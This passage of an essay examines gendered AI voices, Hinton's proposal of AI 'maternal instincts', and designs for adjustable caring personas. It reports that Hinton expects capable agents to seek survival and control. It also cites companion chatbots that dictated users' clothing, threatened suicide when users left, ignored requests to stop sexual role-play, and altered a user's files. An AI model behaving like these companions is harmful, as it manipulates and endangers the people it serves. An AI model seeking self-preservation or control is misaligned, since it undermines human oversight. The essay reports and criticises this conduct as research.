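Children said the word matter-of-factly to the agents, but 11 of the 13 who used it with a parent did so playfully, and several parents called it an inside joke. One child asked, "Why are you acting like part of the robots?" Most children waited politely for the researcher to finish a very slow question, though some smirked.

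Children picked up a way of speaking from a machine in minutes, but they were selective and used it most with their parents. This is only partly reassuring, because a child who would never order a stranger about may still do it to a mother. "Bungo" is a harmless nonsense word, and a child might be more careful with a phrase they know is rude. The study did not compare male and female voices.

Adults show less sign of carry-over. *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?*, from Neuroscience News, reports that researchers at Brigham Young University surveyed and observed 274 people and concluded that digital assistants were not making adults ruder. It adds that children may be different. But a study without random assignment can't establish how the same people would have behaved if they had never owned a device.

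The closest existing test of whether people go on to treat women differently is a second experiment by Yang and colleagues, which used random assignment. Its 637 participants played ten rounds with a good or poor version of Jennifer, Charles or the nameless assistant. Participants then chose a human assistant for ten more rounds from Mary, Elizabeth, Thomas and Richard, knowing that all four were equally good. In every group, more than 60% picked a woman. The share was highest, at 69.6%, among those who had played with the poor version of Charles, compared with 63.1% for the poor version of Jennifer, but the difference was not statistically significant.

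The one clear difference was among female participants. After a poorly performing Charles, 73.1% of them chose a woman, compared with 52.5% after a poorly performing Jennifer. Given the group sizes, that is about 38 of 52 women against 21 of 40. The difference is only just significant, and Yang and colleagues made several such comparisons. Even if the effect is real, it means a bad male assistant put women off choosing men, which is not what critics of female defaults fear. Men's choices showed no significant carry-over. The experiment measured whom people picked, not how they treated that person afterwards.

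People may also apply gender stereotypes less to newer AI. Liu (2024), in *Gender identity and influence in human-machine communication*, first observed 36 people with Alexa and then had 250 people talk to a gendered chatbot. Their tone, engagement and ratings varied with the pairing of the user's gender and the machine's. In two further experiments with GPT-powered agents that had lifelike human images, those patterns were "hardly replicated". If people no longer respond to the machine as a woman or a man, they have fewer gendered habits to carry over to other people. However, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a longitudinal study in which people who saw their companion as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. Habits may therefore carry over less from a kitchen speaker than from a companion that users confide in.

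### A female voice among men

A gendered voice can also affect how people behave with each other while it is in the conversation, before any habit has formed. *The Sound of Support* (Hwang and Won, 2024), a Cornell University study, analysed 178 people in 60 online teams of three, each with either two men and one woman or two women and one man. Each team did one task with a female-sounding agent and another with a male-sounding one. The agent contributed an idea or an argument after every three human turns. When the task was to think of ways to save water and energy, women who were alone among men produced more ideas if the agent sounded female. They also produced more ideas than women in mostly female teams.

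The voice had no overall effect on performance or on how people rated the experience. The benefit appeared only when Hwang and Won analyzed women and men separately. Each team brainstormed only once, so the result depends on 30 lone women, or roughly 15 for each voice. According to the abstract, these women also talked more with a female agent, but the results section describes that difference as less prominent. The abstract also reports that lone men talked more with a male-sounding agent, but the results section reports that they talked more with a female-sounding one.

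Voices may still matter here. In *Exploring how gender-anonymous voice avatars influence women's performance*, women solved computing problems with two men, and spoke for longer and scored higher when software disguised the men's voices. Hwang and Won's agent contributed ideas as a colleague, which suggests that a female voice can help women when the agent does more than take orders. Hwang and Won did not test whether the women kept speaking up after they stopped working with the agent.

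### An experiment in homes

Liu's *Exploring Gender Biases in Language Patterns of Human-Conversational Agent Conversations* (2024) proposes a direct test of how people treat women after using a conversational agent. Participants would do a task with a female, male or neutral agent acting as either a personal assistant or a technical expert, then chat with a woman. The design could separate the effect of hearing a woman's voice from the effect of hearing it take orders. The four studies in Liu's dissertation concentrated on how people talked to and rated the agents, so the later conversation with a woman still seems to be unstudied.

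However, one conversation in a laboratory can't reproduce months of living with a voice assistant. To settle the matter, researchers would have to randomly assign families a feminine, masculine or gender-ambiguous voice for the same assistant, and keep the voice and wording fixed for perhaps six months. A fourth group would get a device with the same functions but no voice. Ideally, none of the families would have owned a voice assistant before.

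The device's logs would show how people treated the machine, and asking children questions like Song-Nichols and Young's before and after would show whether their beliefs had changed. To measure behaviour, each child could ask an unfamiliar woman and an unfamiliar man for help, with both adults following the same slow script. Coders who did not know which voice the family had would count interruptions, orders and thanks. Since Hiniker and colleagues found the most carry-over with parents, the researchers should also record some ordinary evenings at home to see whom the child interrupts and who gets sent to find missing things. Adults could do a similar task by phone with a male and a female assistant.

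The most important measure is the gap between how someone treats women and how they treat men. If it widens only in homes with a feminine voice, the objection is correct. If children in all three voice groups become curt with everyone, the problem is giving orders to a machine, and changing the voice won't help. If their answers about jobs change but their manners don't, the assistant has strengthened a stereotype but has not so far changed their behaviour.

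Any effect on manners is probably small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two voices, the researchers would need about 400 families per group, or 1,600 in all. That would be very expensive for a university but manageable for a company that sells smart speakers and already chooses their default voice.

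## Choosing between a mother, several carers and no family role

A company that builds a caring system has to decide which human relationship, if any, the system's care should resemble before it chooses a voice, and it can't wait for an experiment with 1,600 families to finish. It could model the system on a mother who knows best and is always there, treat it as one helper among a child's parents, grandparents and neighbours, or sell it as a useful tool and claim no caring role for it. The choice affects how far the system may overrule its user and when it should bring in another person.

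### Hinton's proposal

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has made the best-known case for modelling AI on a mother. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports his talk at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that August. Hinton expects any capable AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control. An agent can't finish any task after someone has switched it off. People can't count on dominating an agent that is far more intelligent than they are. The only example Hinton knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. The baby can do this only because she cares what happens to it. Hinton therefore wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts", so that it cares more about people than about itself.

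The argument is strongest once a machine is very intelligent, because it might then look for ways round a rule it didn't want to keep. A machine that wanted people to live would have a reason to protect that wish, and Hinton expects most AI mothers to keep their maternal instinct because they "don't want us to die". According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he also thinks that only such AIs could protect people from rogue ones.

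Hinton's confidence in giving AI maternal instincts has seemed to vary. Contemporary Quotations' *Hinton and AI* quotes him calling it "the only good outcome" in August 2025. When a Canadian senator asked him the following February how a government might legislate for maternal instincts, he answered, "We don't even know if it is possible" (Senate of Canada's *Evidence*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), in October 2026 he questioned whether a protective drive would last in systems that can rewrite their own code. His proposal depends on that drive lasting, since otherwise it would be no more than a rule.

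Three days later, Geoffrey Hinton gave the Gödel Lecture in Vienna, which TU Wien Informatics advertised as including a new way to think about coexisting with superintelligent AI (*Vienna Gödel Lecture 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton*, 2026). In News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* (2026), he says developers should put as much effort into making AI kind as into making it clever. He would train a model on good behaviour first and show it bad behaviour only once it could recognise that behaviour as bad. He compares today's method, which trains a model on everything and then corrects it with human feedback, to painting over a rusty car.

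Hinton's concern in all of this is superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. He isn't proposing a household product.

### Care as a training requirement

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tries to make care something a developer can require in training. Balogh first reverses the roles, so that the AI is the child and a "mother" network brings it up and then leaves. The child lives in a small simulated world where people called Anna and Béla sometimes get thirsty. It has two steps to meet each request for water, but it also earns rewards for its own task, which Balogh likens to playing a video game. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the child can spend a step replacing it.

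A fixed scale scores what happens to the person as 1 if no harm occurs, 0.2 if a request goes unmet and 0 if the person is poisoned. The child learns to score each action by its later consequences as well as its immediate effect. In Balogh's notation, the target is g\*(s, a) = 1 − C(s, a), where C is the lowest limit on harm that the child can guarantee if it takes action a in situation s. The child may choose only actions that score at least 0.5, or the highest-scoring actions if none reaches 0.5, regardless of how much reward the others offer.

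Suppose Anna has asked for water, two steps remain and the water is poisoned. If the child keeps playing for one step, nobody is hurt immediately, but there is too little time left to replace the water and then serve her, so C is 0.8 and the action scores 0.2. Giving her the water scores 0. Replacing it scores 1 and is the only action the child may take.

Balogh proves that a learner whose goals and inputs leave out what happens to other people will learn the same behaviour however developers label the harm. Care therefore has to come from outside the learner's own goals. Balogh also shows that multiplying an action's value by its care score isn't enough, because a large enough reward will outweigh the score. No reward can override a veto. In an experiment that added a second simulated world about speech, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes and used no harmful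 word in the 270 that tested speech.

These guarantees hold in a world that needs only 27 descriptions of a situation and an action. Balogh defers the problem of recognising the same need in differently worded requests, which is much of what a chatbot has to do. Balogh also has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the mechanism, so Hinton's most important claim remains untested.

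Designers can use the method without casting any part of it as a mother. The supervising network could have any name, and a sensor could do part of its work. A companion app's "own reward" might be the minutes users spend talking to it. Its developers could forbid certain harms, so that no number of extra minutes could outweigh them. They could also give the app any persona or none.

### Objections to an AI mother

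*AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) reports that Hinton wants "AI mothers rather than AI assistants" because people can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". This may be realistic for a superintelligence, which nobody could dismiss anyway, but it would be a serious fault in a product. People must be able to switch off a home assistant, ignore its advice and move to a competitor, and a persona with a mother's authority makes each of these feel like a small betrayal.

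The image also idealises mothers. Real mothers lose patience, have jobs and friends, and sometimes control their children while calling it concern. A defender of Hinton can reply that developers would copy only the priority a good mother gives to her baby's welfare, and not her exhaustion. The reply is fair for superintelligence, but it makes matters worse for a companion with a woman's voice, because a mother who never tires would reinforce the expectation of endless patience that worried West and colleagues.

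Boran calls the proposal sexist, though not necessarily in intent, because it treats care as feminine and women's self-sacrifice as natural. She cites a line from Fortune about giving AI "the qualities of traditional femininity". That phrase is Rogelberg's summary, and Hinton also talks about AI that will "parent" people. Still, Hinton keeps returning to mothers when he could have said "parents" throughout.

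In *Maternal Thinking* (1989), the philosopher Sara Ruddick described mothering as the work of keeping a child alive, helping it grow and raising it to be acceptable to other people. On her account, a man who does this work is mothering too, and Hinton would be asking for skills and commitments that anyone can learn.

This preserves most of the idea, but not the word "instinct" and probably not "mother". Ruddick chose "mothering" over "parenting" partly because women have done most of the work and she didn't want to hide that. An app that calls itself a mother keeps the association with women without helping the women who do the work. A design team can check whether it needs the word by replacing "mother" with "father" throughout the specification. If the system should behave just as before, the team can drop "mother". If someone now expects the system to be stricter or less available at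 night, the team has found a stereotype in its plans.

Another objection is that care depends on biology. According to Boran, the philosopher Paul Thagard argues that maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes researchers who agree with Thagard but don't think chemistry is the whole problem, partly because simulated emotion is "strategic". By contrast, Hinton said in Vienna that any system that processes information might have subjective experiences, whether it is made of nerve cells or silicon, News.at reports.

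A product team doesn't have to settle this, because Balogh's network fetches the water without having hormones. But the objection means a gentle manner is poor evidence of how a system will behave once its incentives change, and a consumer product's incentives are largely those of its maker. For example, a companion that is kind to subscribers may be much less kind when they try to cancel.

Hinton's image also treats every adult as a baby. According to BetaKit, one of his slides said that AI mothers should want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed publicly and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection holds for most users, because an adult who wants help with a tax form or a crying child has already grown up. Good mothers do bring up children who can leave home, and *Computational Frameworks for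 Human Care* (Christian, 2025) includes this in its account of true care, which helps people to look after each other and to stop needing it. But Hinton's babies never catch up with their mother, because she will always be more intelligent.

### Care shared among several people

The lone, devoted mother was also probably never the normal pattern of human care. In *Mothers and Others* (2009), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued that early human mothers could not have raised such slow-growing, hungry children alone. Fathers, grandmothers, older siblings and unrelated helpers held and fed the babies. Anthropologists call these helpers "alloparents". A chimpanzee mother, by contrast, rarely lets anyone else hold her newborn. Hrdy also argued that a human mother's commitment to her baby depends partly on how much support she expects. If so, the devotion that Hinton wants to copy evolved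 among people who had help. This undermines the idea that care by one tireless woman is the natural model for a machine, though it doesn't prove that shared care is better today.

*A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, by the psychologist Gopnik, also starts from a wide circle of carers, including uncles, baby-sitters and preschool teachers. She thinks their skills could help with the alignment problem, the task of making an AI's goals fit human ones. Like Balogh, she casts the AI as the child. Carers pass on their values but leave children room to form new ones, and she thinks people may one day have to do the same for intelligent machines. She also distinguishes care from a bargain, because a father extends his own interests to include those of his helpless infant rather than trading favours with it.

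Christian traces how AI training has moved towards this kind of relationship and where it still falls short. In early reinforcement learning, a designer set a numerical reward and the machine pursued it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine infers people's goals from their behaviour and adopts them. But a machine that adopts every goal it infers will help a compulsive gambler to gamble. Many chatbots have since learned from raters who choose the better of two answers. Christian compares the result to the answer a focus group would most approve of, which may not suit the particular family asking.

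The political theorist Joan Tronto offers a practical way to divide up care. She and Berenice Fisher described four stages: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and seeing how the person responds. In *Caring Democracy* (2013) she added a fifth, "caring with", which concerns whether a society shares out care fairly. She also described the "passes" that excuse some people from caring, for example when a man's paid job counts as his contribution.

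A plural caregiving model applies these ideas to a product by treating care as shared among several people of any gender, with the AI at most one helper among them. A home assistant might notice that a child's inhaler is running out and order another, but a named adult stays responsible for managing the asthma, and someone who knows the child checks whether the treatment is working. Going through the stages one by one also shows where care still falls on women, since a couple may split the tasks evenly while the mother does all the work of noticing what is needed.

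Adding an AI helper to a household doesn't by itself spread the work of caring. Hester's *The Automated Heart* describes a 2014 advertisement for Jibo, a small companion robot that its makers presented as "one of the family". Jibo photographs a birthday party and reads a little girl a story. The women organise the party, knead the dough and cook Thanksgiving dinner, while the father has no lines. The narrator calls Jibo "this guy", but the robot's masculine persona does nothing to spread the work.

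Respess (2026) suggests in *Care Norms and Carebots* that the human carers in such a group should set the standards of good care and could admit robots as apprentices, though they have no duty to train their own replacements. In the care ethics that Respess draws on, these standards grow out of particular relationships, and robots are still poor at improvising as a relationship changes.

The plural model doesn't suit people who have nobody to share care with, and they may be the keenest users of a companion. An assistant that coordinates a family can also take over too much. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, warns that if AI handles people's scheduling and communication, they may get out of practice at making requests, keeping promises and repairing trust. An assistant that quietly rewrites the family rota would have this effect. It would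 do better to help a mother tell her partner that she needs two nights off a week, and let the two of them work out which nights.

### No caring role at all

Some critics think companies should stop describing AI as caring. In July 2026, Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney objected in *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’* to terms ranging from "wellbeing assistants" to the "genuine care" in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. They wrote for the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, and one of them runs Scottish Care.

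They worry first about "care-washing", in which warm language hides how a product keeps people talking and collects data about their speech, movements and health. They point out that the caring thing to do is sometimes to discourage someone from using the product. They also fear that people who accept that software can "care" will come to expect less human company for those who need looking after. Their last concern is the harm to carers, many of them women, whom society has long undervalued. Powerful, male-dominated companies gain the moral standing of care work, while governments may see AI as a reason to spend less on the people who do it.

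Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues concede that the attention might make care work more visible. They also want technology to support care professionals and help people live independently, but say it "must remain a tool". Their approach, "Civic AI", draws on Tronto and asks for systems that are attentive, responsive and accountable. It is therefore closer to the plural model than their criticism first suggests. Both approaches allow AI to do some of the work of care, and they differ mainly on whether it should ever present itself as a carer.

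They argue from incentives and don't measure how much harm the words do compared with flattery or hours of use. Plainer words also wouldn't stop people from getting attached. Hester describes how Jibo's owners campaigned to save the robot and posted tributes when its makers announced in 2019 that its servers would shut down, even though it could do much less than the advertisement had promised. A company that calls its chatbot a tool still has to plan for users who confide in it. But the criticism does support leaving "I care about you" out of the script, because the system's makers can't show that it's true. The system can truthfully say "I can help you find someone to talk to" instead.

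### A tired parent at 3 a.m.

Suppose Sam's five-month-old has woken for the fourth time. Sam's partner, Alex, is asleep in the next room. Sam types, "I can't do this any more. How do I get her to sleep?"

Under every model, the system should ask whether the baby seems ill and whether Sam is afraid of hurting her or anyone else, and give emergency or medical contacts if either is true. It should also tell Sam that it is all right to put the baby down safely in her cot and leave the room for a few minutes. After that, the models lead to different products.

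| | AI mother | Plural caregiving | No caring role |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | Decides what is best for Sam and presses the point | Sam decides, with help from other carers | Sam decides, using the information it gives |
| **Availability** | Talks for as long as Sam wants, every night | Answers at any hour, but keeps night conversations short | Answers when Sam asks and never starts a conversation |
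| **Handing over** | Late, because it acts as the main carer | Early, to a person Sam chooses or to a human service | Gives contacts and leaves the rest to Sam |
| **Ending** | Has no natural end | Does less as Sam needs less | Sam closes the app |

Authority matters most when Sam wants something harmful. If Sam asks how much of an adult sleeping pill to give the baby, every version should refuse, just as a pharmacist would, and the AI doesn't need to be a mother to justify refusing. A request that is harmless in itself, such as chatting until five, is harder to judge. Christian lists several grounds on which a carer might refuse a request, including what the person's future self would want. The next day, Sam would probably prefer to have slept. An AI mother might end the conversation for that reason. A plural assistant would mention it once and accept the answer, since Sam is an adult. If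 Sam dislikes even that, the amount of such advice can be adjustable.

Constant availability is the best thing about all three products at 3 a.m., when friends are asleep. But it could also lead Sam to turn to an AI mother every night, leaving Alex unaware of how bad things have become. Tronto would recognise this as a new kind of pass, because Alex never has to get up if the machine helps Sam through the night.

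The plural assistant therefore asks, "Is there anyone who could take over for an hour?", which the others might not. It must not guess the answer from anyone's gender. It shouldn't assume that Alex needs to sleep before work if Sam is the mother, or tell Sam to fetch the baby's mother if he is the father. When Sam says that Alex is next door, it can suggest waking Alex and offer a sentence to say. Rousse would ask whether the system supports or replaces people's own efforts to put a problem into words. At 3 a.m. a ready-made sentence seems a reasonable shortcut. The next afternoon, Sam and Alex should work out the nights themselves, and the assistant can offer to remind Sam to bring it up with Alex.

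If Sam is a single parent, the assistant can offer a night-time nurse line or a parents' helpline now, and help Sam think of someone to ask in the morning. It shouldn't message a grandmother without permission just because her number is in the phone. If the family has recorded who shares the care, the assistant can suggest one of those people, but Sam still decides whether to call.

None of these writers tested the three models on real parents, so the choice rests on argument. For a system that families will use for months, the plural model seems best, mainly because Alex can hold a baby and software can't. It also demands the most from the company, because handovers have to work and an unanswered helpline is worse than no helpline. A company that can't maintain them should sell a plain tool and describe it as one. The case for an AI mother is weakest in this setting, because the authority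 and permanence that Hinton wants in a superintelligence are the features that would do Sam's household the most harm.

The company also has to plan how the relationship will end. In Ray Bradbury's 1950 story "The Veldt", which Christian discusses, an automated house has become "wife and mother", and the children rebel when their father plans to switch it off. Once Sam's baby sleeps through the night, the assistant should take up less of Sam's attention, offer to pass on any useful notes to Alex and let Sam delete the rest. If Sam cancels the subscription, the company should confirm this without saying that the assistant will miss them.

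## Building caring roles that users can adjust

Sam may want gentle encouragement at 3 a.m., while Alex may prefer a list of things to try. One assistant can suit them both if its caring role is made up of separate settings that each of them can change. If the company offers only ready-made characters, such as a kindly mother and a brisk male coach, anyone who wants kindness has to choose the female character.

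### Four functions of a relationship

Research in moral psychology offers a way to take such characters apart. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025), in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, describe each type of relationship as a mixture of four functions:

- **Care:** meeting someone's basic needs without making the help conditional on a return.
- **Hierarchy:** one person having authority over the other.
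- **Transaction:** keeping track of benefits so that both sides get a fair deal.
- **Mating:** sex, and finding and keeping an intimate partner.

People's expectations of a relationship depend on how strongly each function applies to it. In earlier research that Reinecke and colleagues build on, a representative sample of Americans thought siblings should care for each other a great deal, with little hierarchy or exchange and no sex. They expected less care between a boss and an employee, but more hierarchy and exchange. These profiles predicted moral judgements better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did. For example, people thought it worse to refuse a reasonable order in a hierarchical relationship, and worse to neglect someone's emotional needs in a caring one.

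Gender isn't one of the four functions. People do expect different things of mothers and fathers, and Reinecke and colleagues warn in a footnote that developers may program AI carers with biased gender norms. But a designer can decide how much care and authority a role involves without deciding whether a woman fills it. Care and authority can also vary independently. For example, over the past century, doctors have moved from making decisions for patients to making decisions with them, while still looking after them.

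The scheme needs some adapting for AI. Friends look after each other, but Reinecke and colleagues assume that AI has no needs, so only the user can receive care. Exchange also works differently, because the user pays a subscription to a company that takes no part in the conversation. The researchers propose surveys to find out which norms people apply to AI, but have no results yet. They leave out the roles of parent and sibling because they find it hard to imagine an AI in them, though some users have built an AI mother or grandmother.

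### From "motherly" to seven settings

The four functions are too broad to serve as controls, because "more care" could mean kinder words or more notifications. A designer can divide care into four settings: warmth (how much concern the system expresses), availability (when it answers), initiative (when it starts a conversation) and memory (what it keeps about the user). Hierarchy becomes a setting for authority (how hard the system presses its advice). Directness needs a separate control, because people can be blunt without having authority or polite while giving orders. Gender cues are a seventh setting, which doesn't come from any of the four functions.

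In a caring product, the rules about exchange and mating are better fixed than left for users to adjust. The system never suggests that the user owes it company or gratitude, and never flirts. A company that also sells romantic companions to adults can make romance a separate role that a user must choose.

Suppose a company is designing a helper for Tomasz, who is 78, lives alone and takes a blood-pressure tablet every morning. If the brief describes "a motherly helper who makes sure he looks after himself", the writers have to guess what "motherly" means, and the helper's behaviour also depends on how the language model interprets the word. Defining settings instead requires the writers to decide what the helper should do.

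| Setting | What "motherly" might have meant | What the specification says |
|---|---|---|
| **Warmth** | Pet names and constant concern | Friendly, and responds to how he feels before giving advice |
| **Directness** | Hints and coaxing | Says plainly that he may have missed a tablet |
| **Authority** | Nags until he gives in | Reminds him twice, then leaves it to him |
| **Initiative** | Checks on him all day | Speaks first only for the tablet and for reminders he has set |
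| **Memory** | Knows everything about him | Keeps what he has told it, in a list he can read and delete |
| **Availability** | Always there | Answers at any hour, but sends nothing between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. |
| **Gender cues** | A woman | Chosen separately |

Tomasz can change most of this. If he wants more nagging, he can raise the authority setting to four reminders or have the last one sent to his son. A simpler product might need only three or four of these settings.

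The company can now give the same specification to Grace, who has a feminine voice, to Peter, who has a masculine one, and to Wren, which has a gender-ambiguous voice and goes by "it". If Tomasz hasn't ticked off his tablet by half past eight, all three ask, "Have you taken this morning's tablet?" If he says he has stopped taking it because it makes him dizzy, all three say they're sorry to hear it, suggest ringing his doctor or pharmacist today and offer to find the number. They also use the same tone, so Grace doesn't call him "dear" and Peter isn't any sterner.

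Changing a persona's name may also change its behaviour. An instruction to be feminine could lead the model to use pet names, as in Fadaei and colleagues' experiment, which would make the persona warmer even though nobody had changed the warmth setting. Describing each behaviour in full, without using the persona's name or pronoun, should help. The company still has to compare the three personas' answers before release.

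Tomasz may also find the same words unsettling in a male voice, as West and colleagues' focus groups did. If Peter sounds wrong to him, he can switch to Wren or Grace and keep everything else. Which of them he should start with is a separate decision.

### How a persona is made

A persona has several layers. The developer first trains the model by showing it examples and rewarding some answers over others, which gives it a habitual manner. A company that builds a product on the model then adds system instructions, a text that the model reads before every conversation and that users seldom see. The company may also offer presets, which are ready-made characters. Users can also write their own description. In the Chinese and American apps that *The AI Amplifier Effect* examined, they can specify what the character is for, what it looks and sounds like, and how it should address them.

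The developer of the underlying model limits what companies and users can change. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as published in January 2026, lets a company that uses the model (an "operator") give it another name and personality, and lets users adjust it further within the operator's limits. Whatever its persona, Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, likewise ranks OpenAI's rules above the operator's, and the operator's above the user's. A company could build Grace, Peter and Wren under either document.

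A model doesn't always follow written instructions. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code and prompts of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants built on similar mechanisms. They didn't run the software, so their findings cover how developers set it up, not how it behaved. For both companions and assistants, whether a limit would hold depended on whether it was enforced in code or only written in a prompt.

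The difference between enforcing a limit in code and putting it in a prompt is clearest when an assistant acts on its own initiative. The assistant Sentient uses code to hold back notifications during quiet hours, while GAIA has only a prompt telling the model not to repeat offers the user has declined. An add-on for AI companions, dylan-heartbeat, runs the model after a period of silence and sends its output to the user's phone unless the model explicitly chooses to do nothing. Tomasz's quiet hours should therefore be enforced in code, because a model instructed not to disturb him at night may still make an exception.

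Memory can also change the role without the user noticing. GAIA records only facts that users have stated, to avoid storing its own guesses as facts about them. A companion called Miru also stores the model's impressions of the user, including what upsets them, and its prompt describes a long absence as a possible sign of coldness. If Tomasz spent two weeks at his son's, a helper built this way might greet him as though he had neglected it.

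Designers need to define carefully what a delete button does, because some of the systems hide a deleted or outdated record but keep it in storage. In Ombre Brain, a memory component, memories fade unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled, so it might lose a recipe that Tomasz wanted to keep and retain a quarrel he would rather forget.

Feng and colleagues also found that the consequences of a refusal differed greatly across companions. After a user turns down a game, N.E.K.O waits longer before suggesting another. Miru writes the user's response to its messages into its record of the relationship, and the researchers found no code that shows this record to the user. A control labelled "fewer messages" should work like N.E.K.O's pause, and the settings should show how long the pause lasts.

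### What users build

*The AI Amplifier Effect* gives some idea of what users do when they can shape an AI's role. It reports interviews with 30 people with AI partners, mostly women, from a Chinese-language online community. Nineteen designed or chose their partner with their own emotional needs in mind. One withdrawn woman created a lively young male character who encourages her to go out and meet people. A man chose a preset that displays the character's unspoken thoughts, because his former girlfriend had always made him guess what she wanted.

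Both wanted a particular behaviour, encouragement in one case and plain speaking in the other, which a persona of any gender could have provided. The personas were romantic partners, though, so their gender presumably mattered too. It needn't matter as much in a helper that reminds people to take their tablets.

The woman with the lively partner also built a version of her dead grandmother. At first it seemed to her like a stereotype of an old person, because it insisted on early bedtimes and particular foods. She had asked for her grandmother, and the model had added the authority without being told to. Later, one reply made her cry while she was crossing the street, though she no longer remembers its wording. Separate settings could have removed the lectures about bedtime, but it is less clear whether they could have produced the reply that moved her.

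Users can make much deeper changes without being programmers. Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions, including six who had never programmed before. One deleted much of her companion's system prompt after it complained that the prompt was too controlling. Another lets hers act freely but makes it ask before paying for a takeaway. A third limited her companion to read-only access after it altered files on her computer.

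These women knew how their companions worked but still felt that the companions made their own choices. One woman had set a timer to wake her companion, which then looked up a school she had once regretted not attending. She said that the waking was programmed but that what the companion did next was its own decision. A settings page gives people control but probably won't stop them from getting attached.

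Customising can also affect trust. Neuroscience News' *Siri and Alexa Reimagined* describes a Penn State experiment in which 401 people listened to a voice assistant. One group chose from five voices, another got a random voice, and a third also got a random voice but believed that the software had matched it to their personality. People who felt that the assistant resembled them found it more attractive. Those who had chosen its voice also found it more credible the more it seemed like them, though choosing a voice doesn't appear to have been enough on its own.

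This is a problem for a company hoping to win trust by offering more choice, because the assistant in the experiment was giving people false information about COVID-19. A user who has built a carer to resemble themselves may be slower to doubt it when it is wrong about a medicine. Automatic matching seemed to have the opposite effect. People who were given a voice similar to their own personality resisted its claims, and as many as 38% of the unvaccinated moved towards vaccination after hearing misinformation against it. But only 27% of the participants were unvaccinated, and the researchers say the result needs more study.

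The researchers made a voice sound extroverted by making it louder, faster and lower in pitch. Pitch is also a gender cue, so a liveliness control that lowered it could make Grace sound more masculine. The company would have to adjust speed and loudness first and leave pitch unchanged.

### When users choose the stereotype

Users can still recreate gender stereotypes when gender is separate from the other settings. Someone can choose a young woman's voice, raise warmth and availability, and set authority to zero to create a girlfriend who agrees with everything. Another user can write a boyfriend who tells her what to do.

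Real cases are more complicated than these examples. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, the clearest example of a submissive partner is a male companion. A woman scolds him over trifles until he doubts himself, and says she enjoys his constant apologies. Another participant reluctantly gave her companion the personality of a jealous, controlling ex-boyfriend who swore at her, after reading that people could "tame" an AI. She also told the companion things she had never managed to tell her ex, which may have helped her, although her prompt alone would look like a request for an abusive boyfriend.

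Some users get possessive companions without wanting them. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion was based on a character from a book she didn't know. He seemed a gentleman at first, but when she told him she was going to a party in a dress, he told her to change because she would attract attention. When she tried to leave him, he threatened to kill himself.

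Another woman's companion demanded to know why she had "another man", so she began calling her real boyfriend her "boy best friend". While she was visiting him, the companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she wasn't with it. She called this "very masculine, protective" and didn't much like it.

Female companions could be clingy as well. When one man complained that he was tired of studying, his companion wondered aloud whether he would stop talking to her once his life improved. A man in *The AI Amplifier Effect* felt guilty because his companion went quiet whenever he mentioned going out with female friends. The men's companions made them feel guilty, while the women's gave orders about clothes and other men. This difference fits the stereotypes, but it rests on a handful of cases, and neither study set out to compare male and female personas.

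Chen and Hiniker blame the business model for such behaviour, which they call "relationship-based deceptive patterns", in which a product exploits people's impulse to look after a relationship for the company's benefit. A jealous companion does keep its user talking, but interviews and chat excerpts can't show whether the company intended the jealousy or the model picked it up from romantic fiction or the character's description. In both cases, the jealousy harms the user and the company can prevent it.

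A chatbot can depart from a role even when the user has specified it clearly. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots that a classifier had judged likely to be by teenagers. One user had set up a parent figure, but the chatbot kept turning the relationship sexual. Others wrote that a character carried on after they had told it to stop, or described their persona's body in a way that didn't match the gender they had given it. About a fifth of the posts touched on gendered or sexual scripts of this kind. Because the posts came from searches about attachment and overuse, this figure doesn't show how common the problem is among teenagers.

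Calling a persona a "parent" in the prompt wasn't enough to enforce the taboo against sex between parent and child, even though few taboos are stronger. A product therefore needs a separate check on the model's replies that works regardless of how the persona is described.

### What to leave open and what to fix

There are good reasons to give users a lot of freedom. One of the Reddit users tried out different pronouns with a chatbot because it was less awkward than with a person, and realised that their assigned gender didn't fit. Another enjoyed feeling cared for by maternal characters. A company that banned motherly female characters would take that comfort away and treat femininity as the problem. The stereotype does more harm when a company makes it the default for everyone than when one adult chooses it from a full range of options.

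The strongest argument for restricting an adult's choice would be harm to other people. The evidence that habits learned with a female persona change how users treat women is still thin, so it can't support a ban on deferential girlfriends. The women in Chen and Hiniker's study, by contrast, describe harm to themselves. Limits on behaviour deal with that directly, and they can be the same for Grace, Peter and Wren. In a product for continuing relationships, no setting or prompt should allow the system to:

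- tell users what to wear or whom to see;
- threaten to harm itself, or plead, when a user wants to leave;
- continue with sexual or physical contact in a role-play after the user has said stop;
- turn a caring or family role into a sexual one.

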